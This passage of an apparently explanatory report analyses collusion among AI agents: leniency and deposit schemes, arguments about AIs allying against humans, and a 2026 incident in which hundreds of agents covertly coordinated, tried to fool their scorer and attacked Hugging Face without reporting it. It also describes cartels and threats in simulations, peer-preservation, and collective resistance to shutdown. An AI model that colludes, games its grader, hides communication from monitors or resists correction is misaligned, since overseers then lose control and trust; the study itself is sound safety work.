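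If *R* is 4, silence is better against a silent partner (6 against 4), but reporting is better against a partner that reports (−3 against −10). Mutual silence and mutual reporting are both stable, as in a stag hunt. If an agent thinks its partner will stay silent with probability *p*, silence brings 16*p* − 10 on average and reporting brings 7*p* − 3, so silence is better only when *p* is above 7/9 (about 0.78). An agent whose estimate of *p* falls from 0.85 to 0.75 would therefore switch from silence to reporting. Suspicion alone can end the collusion, even though the reward is smaller than the profit from colluding.

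| Reward for reporting | Trust needed to stay silent |
|---|---|
| 0 (immunity only) | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 6 or more | No amount is enough |

Heavier fines also make silence riskier. With a reward of 4, an agent needs a trust level of 0.78 to stay silent when the fine is 10, and 0.89 when it is 30. But two agents that fully trusted each other would stay silent however large the fine, unless the reward was more than 6.

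A reward can also be too large. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the money. In the example, the partner loses 10 from each report, so a pair that stages reports and splits the proceeds gains only if *R* is above 10. A reward between 6 and 10 avoids this problem while still making reporting the best choice.

### Copies that decide alike

Two copies of one model may both be sure that they will make the same choice, which leaves them only two outcomes to compare. If both stay silent, each gets 6, and if both report, each averages (*R* − 10)/2. With a reward of 8, reporting averages −1, so they stay silent, although reporting would be better against any partner that decides independently. Only a reward above 22 would change this, and a reward that large would make staged reports profitable.

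Silence can be the better choice even if an agent is not certain that its partner will choose as it does. If the agent thinks the two choices will match with probability *s*, and the reward is 8, the expected payoff is 16*s* − 10 for silence and 8 − 9*s* for reporting, so silence is better when *s* is above 0.72. This reasoning applies only to agents that treat their own choice as evidence of their partner's. GPT-5.4 mini did not do so in the similarity experiments by Kundu and colleagues, so the same offer might break collusion between two GPT-5.4 minis but have no effect on another pair.

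An operator could try to remove the symmetry by making the offer to only one copy, chosen at random. That copy would get 8 by accepting and 6 by refusing, and its partner has no matching decision to make. However, copies that decided in advance how to answer such an offer would still refuse it, because a policy of accepting gives each of them an even chance of getting 8 or losing 10.

Real copies may not reason this consistently: those in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at once.

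### Informers among AI agents

Idowu and colleagues propose several ways to apply leniency to AI agents. A platform could spare the first colluding agent that stops and hands over its logs, and offer smaller benefits for later or partial disclosures. It could give a bounty to any agent whose accusation an overseer confirms. It could also run agents that take no part in the market and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. The paper is conceptual and tests none of these proposals.

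One rule it describes, which Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing agents, protects a seller that leaves a cartel. If a seller cuts its price and the others retaliate by cutting theirs, the platform makes up the first seller's lost revenue. In the earlier example with two sellers, the platform could top up the price-war profit of 22.2 per period to the 25 that each earned by colluding. A seller would then lose nothing by cheating, and the cartel would fail however patient the sellers were. Each seller would want to cut its price first, so prices should become competitive at once and the platform should never have to pay.

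Leniency depends on the members of a cartel knowing they are in one, and AI agents may not know. Most of the pairs that Cahyono studied never made an explicit agreement, so such agents might not realize that an offer of immunity for colluding applies to them. A specific question can work better, like the auditor's question about the missing log, which GPT-6-Luna agents answered truthfully.

Agents are also harder to punish than firms. A developer can easily reset, copy or slightly alter an agent, so the agent may escape a penalty attached to its record. If agents do keep lasting identities, colluders may identify an agent that reported them and exclude it from later deals. A human informer can produce emails or minutes, but an agent may offer only a summary or an estimate, which an overseer would find hard to check.

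### Deposits and anonymous reports

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a reporting scheme for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. The scheme tries to let agents gain more from reporting collusion than from taking part in it, rather than forbidding collusion.

1. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system.
2. An agent that knows of a plan to collude can report it anonymously, and must put down a second deposit of the same size.
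3. The system's manager watches whether the accused agents do what the report predicted.
4. If they do, they lose their deposits to the informer. If they do not, the informer loses the deposit it put down with the report.

Only the first valid report earns a reward. A report that arrives after the collusion has begun causing damage earns nothing, so an agent cannot profit from colluding and then again from confessing.

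The scheme assumes an honest manager and agents that care about their payoffs. If *n* agents collude and each has paid a deposit *D*, an informer gets (*n* − 1)*D*, which must be at least what it would earn by colluding. In the worst case, two agents take all the tasks in the system and avoid the cost of doing them. Each then earns half the total value of the tasks, so *D* must be at least that large.

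In the simulations, ten agents chose among 1,000 tasks worth 100 each. If the tasks cost nothing to do, the safe deposit is 50,000. Liu and colleagues used a deposit of 1,000 in their main simulations and recommend at least 2,000 in practice, so their mathematical guarantee does not cover the deposits they used. The worst case is very unlikely, though, because all ten agents together finished only about 70% of the tasks.

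When two agents colluded by physically blocking the others, the group completed 62.3% of its tasks, compared with 70.5% when nobody colluded. In runs with an informer, the figure returned to 70.5%. But these runs included an informer by design, so they don't show whether an agent would choose to report collusion.

The researchers also measured how often agents colluded at different deposits, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With no deposit, the agents always colluded. At the lowest randomness setting, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. With more randomness, the collusion rate fell close to zero for all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

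Removing parts of the scheme gives some idea of which ones reduced collusion. At a deposit of 500, GPT-5.4 agents colluded 53% of the time under the full scheme and 67% of the time when informers got no reward. The agents always colluded without a deposit, so the threat of losing it seems to have reduced collusion more than the reward did, at least at this setting. Anonymity also mattered, since DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85% when informers were not anonymous.

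Liu and colleagues also tried the scheme on two robot arms that competed to pick up two red blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm, and the car began to auction its help to both. Once the instructions described the deposits and rewards, the agents said they would not collude, and several offered to act as informers. The paper gives no counts for this part, so the result is mainly an illustration.

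Colluders could respond with a deposit of their own, which a member forfeits if it reports the others. If the deposit is larger than the reward, reporting no longer pays. The researchers answer that colluders can't punish an informer they can't identify, and use a cryptographic signature to hide the informer among all ten agents. But the colluders know who joined the plan, so in a group of five, a member that did not report has only four suspects, and in a pair it knows who reported. Colluders could also agree that everyone forfeits their deposit if anyone reports, so they don't need to identify the informer.

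The protection against false reports depends on how often the manager believes them. An agent that falsely accuses one other agent risks *D* to win *D*, so it comes out ahead on average if the manager believes more than half of such reports. An agent that falsely accuses four others risks *D* to win 4*D*, so it comes out ahead if the manager believes more than a fifth. The manager rejected every false report in the simulations, but a real one would have to judge messy physical behaviour. A robot arm may miss a block because of a secret agreement or because the block slipped, and Liu and colleagues raise this difficulty as an objection to other ways of detecting collusion. With a report, the manager at least knows what to look for.

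They acknowledge that the scheme may be less effective against irrational or Byzantine agents. An agent that wants to cause damage and does not mind losing its deposit has no reason to stop.

### Drexler's case for competing systems

Deposits and rewards require someone who can fine and pay the agents. People disagree about whether humans could still do this with AI systems far more capable than themselves.

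Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people could get reliable answers from a set of AI systems even if they could not trust any one of them. In his arrangement, some systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find flaws in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the budget and results. He writes that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the underlying idea around 1990.

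Drexler lists conditions that make collusion difficult. There should be many systems, with different histories, knowledge and objectives, and a single defector should be enough to spoil a plot. The systems should have few communication channels and little shared knowledge of their circumstances. Each should make single decisions with no record of earlier ones, so that it cannot use the favours and threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated game.

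Breaking collusion is appealing because a deceptive plan fails if even one critic exposes it. Suppose a plan has to get past 20 critics, each with only a 10% chance of exposing it. If the critics act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals and independent critics improve answers, and a model that starts fresh on each problem gives more stable results. He claims only that collusion is not inevitable, not that every group of AI systems would be safe, so a badly designed group that colludes would not refute him.

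Experiments with current models support the condition about memory better than the one about diversity. Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion among Cahyono's pairs once the reward had stopped. Mixing different models did not reliably prevent collusion in Cahyono's pairs or in Lee's pricing markets.

Some of Drexler's conditions also make leniency less effective. An agent that will not remember a fine has less reason to avoid one, so any reward or penalty has to matter within a single decision. Idowu and colleagues point out that restrictions on communication could prevent an agent from reporting a plot it is part of. A designer who wants agents to report collusion has to block the channels between colluders while leaving agents a channel to the overseer.

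### Why the systems might ally anyway

The calculation with 20 critics holds only if they are independent. If all 20 are copies that react identically, the chance of exposure falls from 88% to 10%. A designer can count copies as a single source and use different models for different roles. But even models from different developers learn from much the same text and may share blind spots that nobody has noticed.

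*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that even systems with conflicting goals could unite against people. The essay begins with two technical routes to an alliance. In one, very capable systems converge on similar ways of reasoning, so each can predict the others by examining its own, much as copies can. In the other, the systems learn to read each other's goals from their code and jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of those goals. Both arrangements exclude people, who can neither predict the systems nor verify their goals.

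The essay's main argument depends on neither of these. It uses an analogy in which an imagined tribe tries to play two rival colonial powers off against each other by secretly offering to help one side and leaking information between them. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe and understand each other far better, so they can reach an agreement faster. They see through the scheme, use the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip in their own negotiations, and finally make a deal that harms the tribe.

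This is a serious objection to any plan that lets the systems talk freely, and Drexler's limits on communication directly address it. *A Common-Sense Case* replies that capable systems could hide messages in ordinary text, and that a hidden message might persuade the system assigned to look for it. The limits would therefore be hard to enforce.

The argument from shared reasoning does not require a communication channel, but it may fail when an AI system knows little about the others' histories and roles. The essay compares the systems to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without having agreed on one. A third suspect, whom the others know less well, tells a different story and gives himself away. In the essay the third suspect stands for humanity, but the poorly informed AI system could be in the same position, since good reasoning alone does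 not tell it which of many possible plots the others have chosen.

The first comment below the essay gives a different reply. If some of the systems partly share human goals, they have that in common and may form a coalition closer to people's interests, while the rest ally only out of necessity. The commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. This reply holds only if developers have partly succeeded in giving at least some systems good goals, which the essay does not assume.

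The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes the idea of rewards in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, which compares the plan to a few children governing a city of feuding sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest.

In the worked example, two agents that could seize the reward and share it would each get 6 + *R*/2 by staying silent. Raising the reward would therefore also raise the payoff for colluding, and the reward would have to exceed 12 instead of 6. If the plot succeeded, nobody would be left to impose the fine of 10. And if the agents stood to gain control of the world's resources, the 6 in the table would rise to more than humans could offer.

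If Anyone Builds It adds that the monitoring systems have to be clever enough to understand every trick but not so clever that they become dangerous themselves. The pressure to collude would be greatest if people used these systems to work out how to control AI permanently. Misaligned systems close to finishing that work would face their last chance to take power, so they would search especially hard for a way to cooperate.

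Drexler wants to prevent the systems from reaching a position where they could take the chest. In his arrangement, no single system both makes a plan and carries it out, and people use advanced AI early to build defences that would hold against a hostile system. In the analogy, the children's rewards also work until the sociopaths become strong enough to take them. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what people could accomplish before that point and whether they would notice reaching it, which no experiment on current models can settle.

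*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, reports that every model evaluated disobeyed its instructions in order to protect another model. A designer therefore cannot assume that AI systems will start out indifferent to each other's survival.

### Planting false suspicions

An operator who wants to break up a colluding pair can truthfully announce that either agent may report the other and that the first to do so will receive a payoff of 4. The announcement creates suspicion by giving each agent a real reason to wonder what its partner will do. The operator could instead falsely tell one agent that its partner is about to report it.

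The lie takes no resources to send, and it can work where the honest offer fails. If two agents trust each other at 0.9, a reward of 4 will not make either of them talk, but one convincing lie could push that trust below 0.78. An operator who can't offer a larger reward, or has no time to arrange one before the agents do harm, might see no alternative. If the agents really are colluding, their reports will be true even though a lie prompted them.

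The most obvious risk is that the agents discover the lie. They may be able to compare what they were told or check a claim against public records. The colonial powers in the LessWrong essay saw through the tribe's leaks because they talked to each other more than to the tribe. If two agents discover the lie, each learns that its partner was loyal and that the operator lied to them, so the attempt may leave them closer than before.

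False warnings also make agents less likely to believe true ones. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner will report, and the operator always warns the agent when the partner is about to do so. The operator also sends false warnings to a fraction *f* of the agents whose partners would stay silent. An agent that knows this should put the chance that a warning is true at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*f*). With a reward of 4, it will report only if this chance is above 0.22, which requires *f* to be below 0.39. If the operator lies to half of these agents, the chance falls to 0.18 and no agent responds to a warning, even a true one. An agent that receives no warning can also be sure that its partner will stay silent.

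The operator would find it hard to keep the practice secret for long. Logs record what agents read, and developers may later train new models on those logs or on public discussion of them. Those models could start out sceptical of anything an operator tells them about another agent, including an accurate report that the agent is faulty.

Planting false suspicions also produces false reports, because the operator usually doesn't know which agents are colluding and so deceives innocent ones too. For example, if 50 of 1,000 pairs of agents are colluding, and a planted warning about the partner leads 80% of the colluding pairs and 10% of the innocent ones to make an accusation, the operator receives 40 true reports and 95 false ones. A deposit like the one in *Breaking the Secret* would discourage some of the false reports, but it would also punish innocent agents for believing the operator.

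The damage can spread to cooperation that people want. An agent that reads a false accusation may store it in memory and bring it to its next task, where the accused is a useful partner. It may also lock the partner out, which would give the partner a real grievance, as the agents in Anthropic's shared codebase soon had. An honest reward can also discourage good cooperation if agents can't tell what counts as collusion, but the operator can fix that by stating the rule more clearly. A lie is much harder to withdraw, because the operator has to persuade the agents that it is now telling the truth.

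A lie about betrayal may also have no effect on agents that collude out of habit, as Cahyono's pairs seem to have done.

Planted falsehoods are easier to justify in a test before deployment. A developer could tell one copy of an agent that its partner had reported it, see what the copy reveals, check the answer against the logs, and then delete the copy's memory. No working team depends on the relationship between the two agents, and the false accusation can't affect either agent's later work. The developer would still have to keep records of these tests out of later training data, or future models might learn to expect the trick.

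## What this means for systems of many interacting agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that their developer had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents mostly helped each other. Nobody had designed the encounter or planted false information, so the incident is rare evidence of how agents treat peers they meet by chance.

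The fullest account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. They had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents because there was so much material. Those agents made some mistakes, so many of the counts are approximate.

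### Strangers that cooperated

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own task, and some tasks were accidentally impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other came from this group. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents on a service they all used, and turned it into a message board. Between July 8 and July 13, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

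The agents divided the work of finding a way to fool the program that scored them. Many accepted assignments from agents they had never dealt with before. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, occasionally under pressure. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to put it off, until another told it that the result would save hundreds of others. METR did not notice any agents free-riding on the others' work.

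This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scoring. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. Most of the roughly 500 agents that never joined were therefore probably absent at the time, rather than having refused.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But for most agents, their peers' example was not the main reason to join. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

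William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in August, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the others. METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did. A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea.

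### Why no rift appeared

Several explanations fit these facts, but nobody has tested them by repeating the episode with one condition changed.

The agents had little to fight over, because one agent's success took nothing from another and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. In Anthropic's shared codebase, by contrast, only one of three agents could get the language it wanted. The two cases differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

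About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR suggests that this similarity may be why they understood each other's terse messages immediately. Similarity alone does not ensure cooperation, though, because the agents that sabotaged each other in the codebase were also copies of one model.

Training probably contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it trained the research model specifically for persistence and teamwork. It believes the models generalised from using this tool to communicating through improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Anderson emphasises obedience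 more. He says OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, played an important part in making them defer to other agents. Neither account is based on a comparison with a model that never had this training.

The agents on the board were also a biased sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents most likely to object may never have seen it, which would help explain why no agent reported the others.

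A shared false belief may also have held the group together. The agents had already worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As a result, hundreds of agents had the same unsolved problem. If they had learned the truth, many might have submitted their answers and left. That would have been a bad outcome for the test, but it shows that correcting a false belief could break up a coalition without making its members distrust each other.

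Some agents showed signs of suspicion. One had asked others to wait, then found that something it relied on had changed, and concluded that someone reckless or malicious was responsible. Another accidentally posted under a peer's name and triggered an action by mistake. A third worried that an impostor might be doing this deliberately. In Anthropic's codebase, agents responded to unexplained interference with sabotage, but some of these agents began signing their messages. Nobody planted a convincing accusation among them, so the incident does not show whether the group would have withstood one.

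### What each kind of training invites

A developer might respond to the incident by training agents to cooperate less. Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, because training for teamwork, for individual credit and for competition can each produce a different failure.

Agents that learn to work as a team may abandon their own task too readily when a group gives them another. They may also learn to write very short messages, which would make them harder for people to monitor. As an example of unwanted teamwork beyond OpenAI's agents, Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers that incident less serious and thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, but says this needs confirming. He says the behaviour would be less worrying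 if training for teamwork explained most of it than if agents had discovered collusion as a generally useful strategy.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution creates different incentives. Agents may let others do the work, claim credit for it, or disguise their own work so that others can't claim it. Suppose two agents do equal work on a problem worth 10 points, and a grader divides the points by apparent contribution. Each should get 5, but an agent that persuades the grader that its partner's half was trivial might get 7, although the solution is no better. Such training would reward agents for misrepresenting each other, which is information manipulation without an outside attacker. This is still a prediction, because the only multi-agent training that companies have publicly described teaches agents to work under an orchestrator.

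Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses, provides some evidence about competition. According to Anderson, after Anthropic introduced training to make Claude models resist exploitation by other agents, the models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

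The same agents both formed cartels and threatened rivals, so hostility and collusion are not opposite ends of one scale. An agent that has learned to pursue profit against resistance may ally with a competitor or threaten it, depending on which is more profitable. Anderson adds that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold their current goals more firmly, which could also make them resist correction by people.

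Adding another model to penalise bad behaviour may not help. If lying or collusion still earns a high reward, agents are under pressure to do it more subtly, or to collude in hiding it from the model that grades them.

### Why safe agents may not make a safe group

A group of agents can do harm even if each agent's work looks acceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had split the operation into harmless-looking pieces and given them to separate sub-agents, so checks on individual agents did not reveal the operation's purpose.

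A similar problem affects corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, extends a well-known model to several agents. In the original model, one agent can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide, and it has a reason to wait for the person's decision if it is unsure what they want. According to Anderson's summary of the paper's result, agents that are individually corrigible can be incorrigible together.

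The following example, which is not from their paper, shows one way this could happen. An agent wants to reserve the last free machine for a job. The job is worth 10 points to its owner with probability 0.6 and does 10 points of damage otherwise. Reserving the machine immediately is worth 2 points on average. Asking the owner first is worth 6, because the owner knows whether the job is harmful and will stop it if it is. A lone agent should therefore ask.

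Now suppose a second agent with a different owner wants the same machine. If one agent asks its owner for approval and the other acts immediately, the one that asks loses the machine. If both act immediately, or both ask and both owners approve, each is equally likely to get it.

| | Rival asks first | Rival acts immediately |
|---|---|---|
| You ask first | 4.2 | 0 |
| You act immediately | 2 | 1 |

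This is a stag hunt. Asking its owner for permission is better for an agent only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also ask is above 0.31. A false rumour that the rival never waits for permission could make both agents bypass their owners, even though either would have asked if alone.

If owners would approve 80% of jobs instead of 60%, trust between agents is no longer enough to make them ask permission. A lone agent still does better by asking, which brings 8 on average, than by acting immediately, which brings 6. But an agent with a rival does better by acting immediately, whatever the rival does. It gets 6 instead of 4.8 if the rival asks, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both agents act without permission.

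The operator can solve this by having the machine accept only jobs that an owner has approved, so that an agent gains nothing by acting early. Designers might also change the agents. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that, in particular cases, designers can induce corrigibility by giving agents suitable beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. But anyone who could later change those beliefs might be able to undo the effect.

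### Labels, signatures and reputations

Hiding the names of model families protects groups that have to reach agreement from splitting into camps. In the voting experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues, camps formed whenever agents saw such names and never otherwise. An operator can easily remove the names from the agents' messages and keep them in its own logs. However, an agent may need the names to know what its partner can do or to find a reviewer from a different family.

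Agents may also sort themselves in other ways. On the improvised message board, some agents sought out others with exactly the same task and formed teams. METR describes these teams as practical collaborations, but any name that reveals an agent's task or owner could become a group label. Giving each agent a random name should avoid this while still letting agents tell their partners apart.

Verifying messages protects agents from impostors. A digital signature can show that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it, but not that an accusation in the message is true. Agents on the board evidently found signatures useful, since at least 19 of them published keys and sent 429 signed messages on the first day. Their scheme did not establish who had originally claimed each name, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

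Signatures help colluders as much as legitimate teams, and these agents used them while coordinating a break-in. An operator could reduce this risk by issuing the signing keys itself and limiting them to approved channels. OpenAI plans to train its models to be more robust to manipulation through unverified channels, but agents might then dismiss a genuine warning because it arrived through an unverified one.

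Reputations give agents a reason to behave well toward partners they will not meet again. Gossip served this purpose in the donation games by Zhu and colleagues, but it can spread false accusations. Basing reputations on facts that the system can check, such as whether an agent delivered its work, would be safer.

Reputation also deters cheating only if an agent's identity is expensive to replace. Suppose an agent gains $5 by cheating once, but its bad record then makes it earn $1 less on each of its next 20 jobs. Cheating loses it $15 overall. But if its owner can buy it a new identity for $2, it gains $3 by cheating. Lasting identities prevent this, but they also make it easier for colluders to punish informers.

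### Introducing co-workers and calling a person

An agent that has been told who else has permission to work on a system is less likely to mistake them for intruders. Telling the agents in Anthropic's codebase about each other's instructions at the start might have prevented much of the sabotage, though nobody has tested this.

The wording of notices about other agents matters. In the stag hunts by El Mir and colleagues, telling agents that some messages were hidden from them almost ended cooperation. A useful notice would identify the other agents and explain what they have been told to do and how to reach them, not just mention that they exist. It could also specify which agents are not colleagues. METR suggests that agents on the message board may have mistaken assignments from their peers for legitimate instructions. The drawback is that potential colluders could use a full list of co-workers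 to find whom to contact.

A notice can prevent a misunderstanding, but when agents' instructions really conflict, a person needs to decide between them. Some of the agents in the codebase asked for a person to do this after they stopped fighting. The agents that considered reporting the Hugging Face attack gave reasons for not doing so that a designer could address. One thought that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and another wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way to report what they had seen. Agents would need an explicit instruction to report and a channel for doing so, and rewarding informers would require the same channel.

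People also have to act on the report. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier version of the message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause a suspicious activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The main drawback is the time it takes to answer agents' questions. If 1,200 agents each asked one question a day and each answer took five minutes, answering them all would take 100 hours of work a day. Waiting can also put a careful agent at a disadvantage, as in the race for the machine, so the system should freeze whatever is in dispute for both sides. An agent could then stall its rivals by inventing disputes, so operators would need to record which agents raise false ones.

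### Mixing models and resetting memories

Using models from different families makes it less likely that all the agents will fail in the same way. Anderson thinks that whatever makes one copy of a model fail is likely to make other copies fail in the same situation, and that developers underestimate this risk. He recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family.

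The investigation of the incident illustrates the problem. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and had disguised its actions. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule that out. They did not test whether a model from another family would have done better.

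Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion in the pricing experiments. OpenAI's two models also worked together on the message board, though they came from the same developer. In a legitimate team, mixing models can cause misunderstandings when the models follow different conventions, and it gives the agents a visible difference that could divide them.

Resetting memory can remove false beliefs, grudges and bad habits, and it ended collusion between Cahyono's pairs once the reward had stopped. But agents can keep information outside their own memory. On July 6, before the attack, OpenAI erased the contents of the earlier message board by replacing the service that held it. Agents had built a new board by July 8. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use, so the model had probably picked up some of the habit in training. During the incident, agents also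 seem to have saved notes on the board so that the notes would survive when the agents' own machines reset.

A thorough reset therefore has to cover the agents' memories and any shared storage, and it may still fail if the model has learned the behaviour in training. It also deletes useful experience and any reputations that agents keep for themselves. Anderson is also concerned that if operators keep breaking up rogue groups, the survivors will tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden.

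### How one safeguard can weaken another

The effects of most of these measures depend on whether people want the agents to cooperate. The table gives the likely effects, several of which nobody has tested.

| Measure | In a useful team | In a colluding group |
|---|---|---|
| Hide family names | Prevents camps | Removes a possible source of division |
| Verify messages | Stops impostors | Helps members trust each other's plans |
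| Keep reputations | Rewards reliable partners | Helps members exclude informers |
| Introduce co-workers | Prevents false alarms | Tells members whom to contact |
| Call a person | Settles conflicting instructions | Gives informers somewhere to report |
| Mix model families | Reduces shared errors but may cause misunderstandings | Sometimes weakens collusion |
| Reset memories | Removes grudges and useful experience | Can end a habit of colluding |

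Calling a person is the only measure here that clearly helps in both columns, so a good place to start is making sure agents have a working way to reach one. The other measures require an operator to decide which agents should work closely together and which should stay independent. For example, agents that write a program together might share signed messages and a list of colleagues, while the agent that checks their work might run on a different model and have no private channel to them.

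Some measures also interfere with each other. A complete reset destroys the lasting record that reputations need, unless the operator stores it where the agents cannot alter it. Mixing model families can weaken a price-fixing group, but it can also split a useful team if the agents can see which family each partner belongs to.

An operator can avoid that last problem by mixing the models and hiding their names. In the voting experiments, mixed groups with hidden model names succeeded more often than groups that saw the true names. A marketplace that wants to prevent price-fixing might instead show sellers which model each rival runs on. Nobody has tested whether this would break up a cartel, and it might replace one large cartel with several smaller ones.
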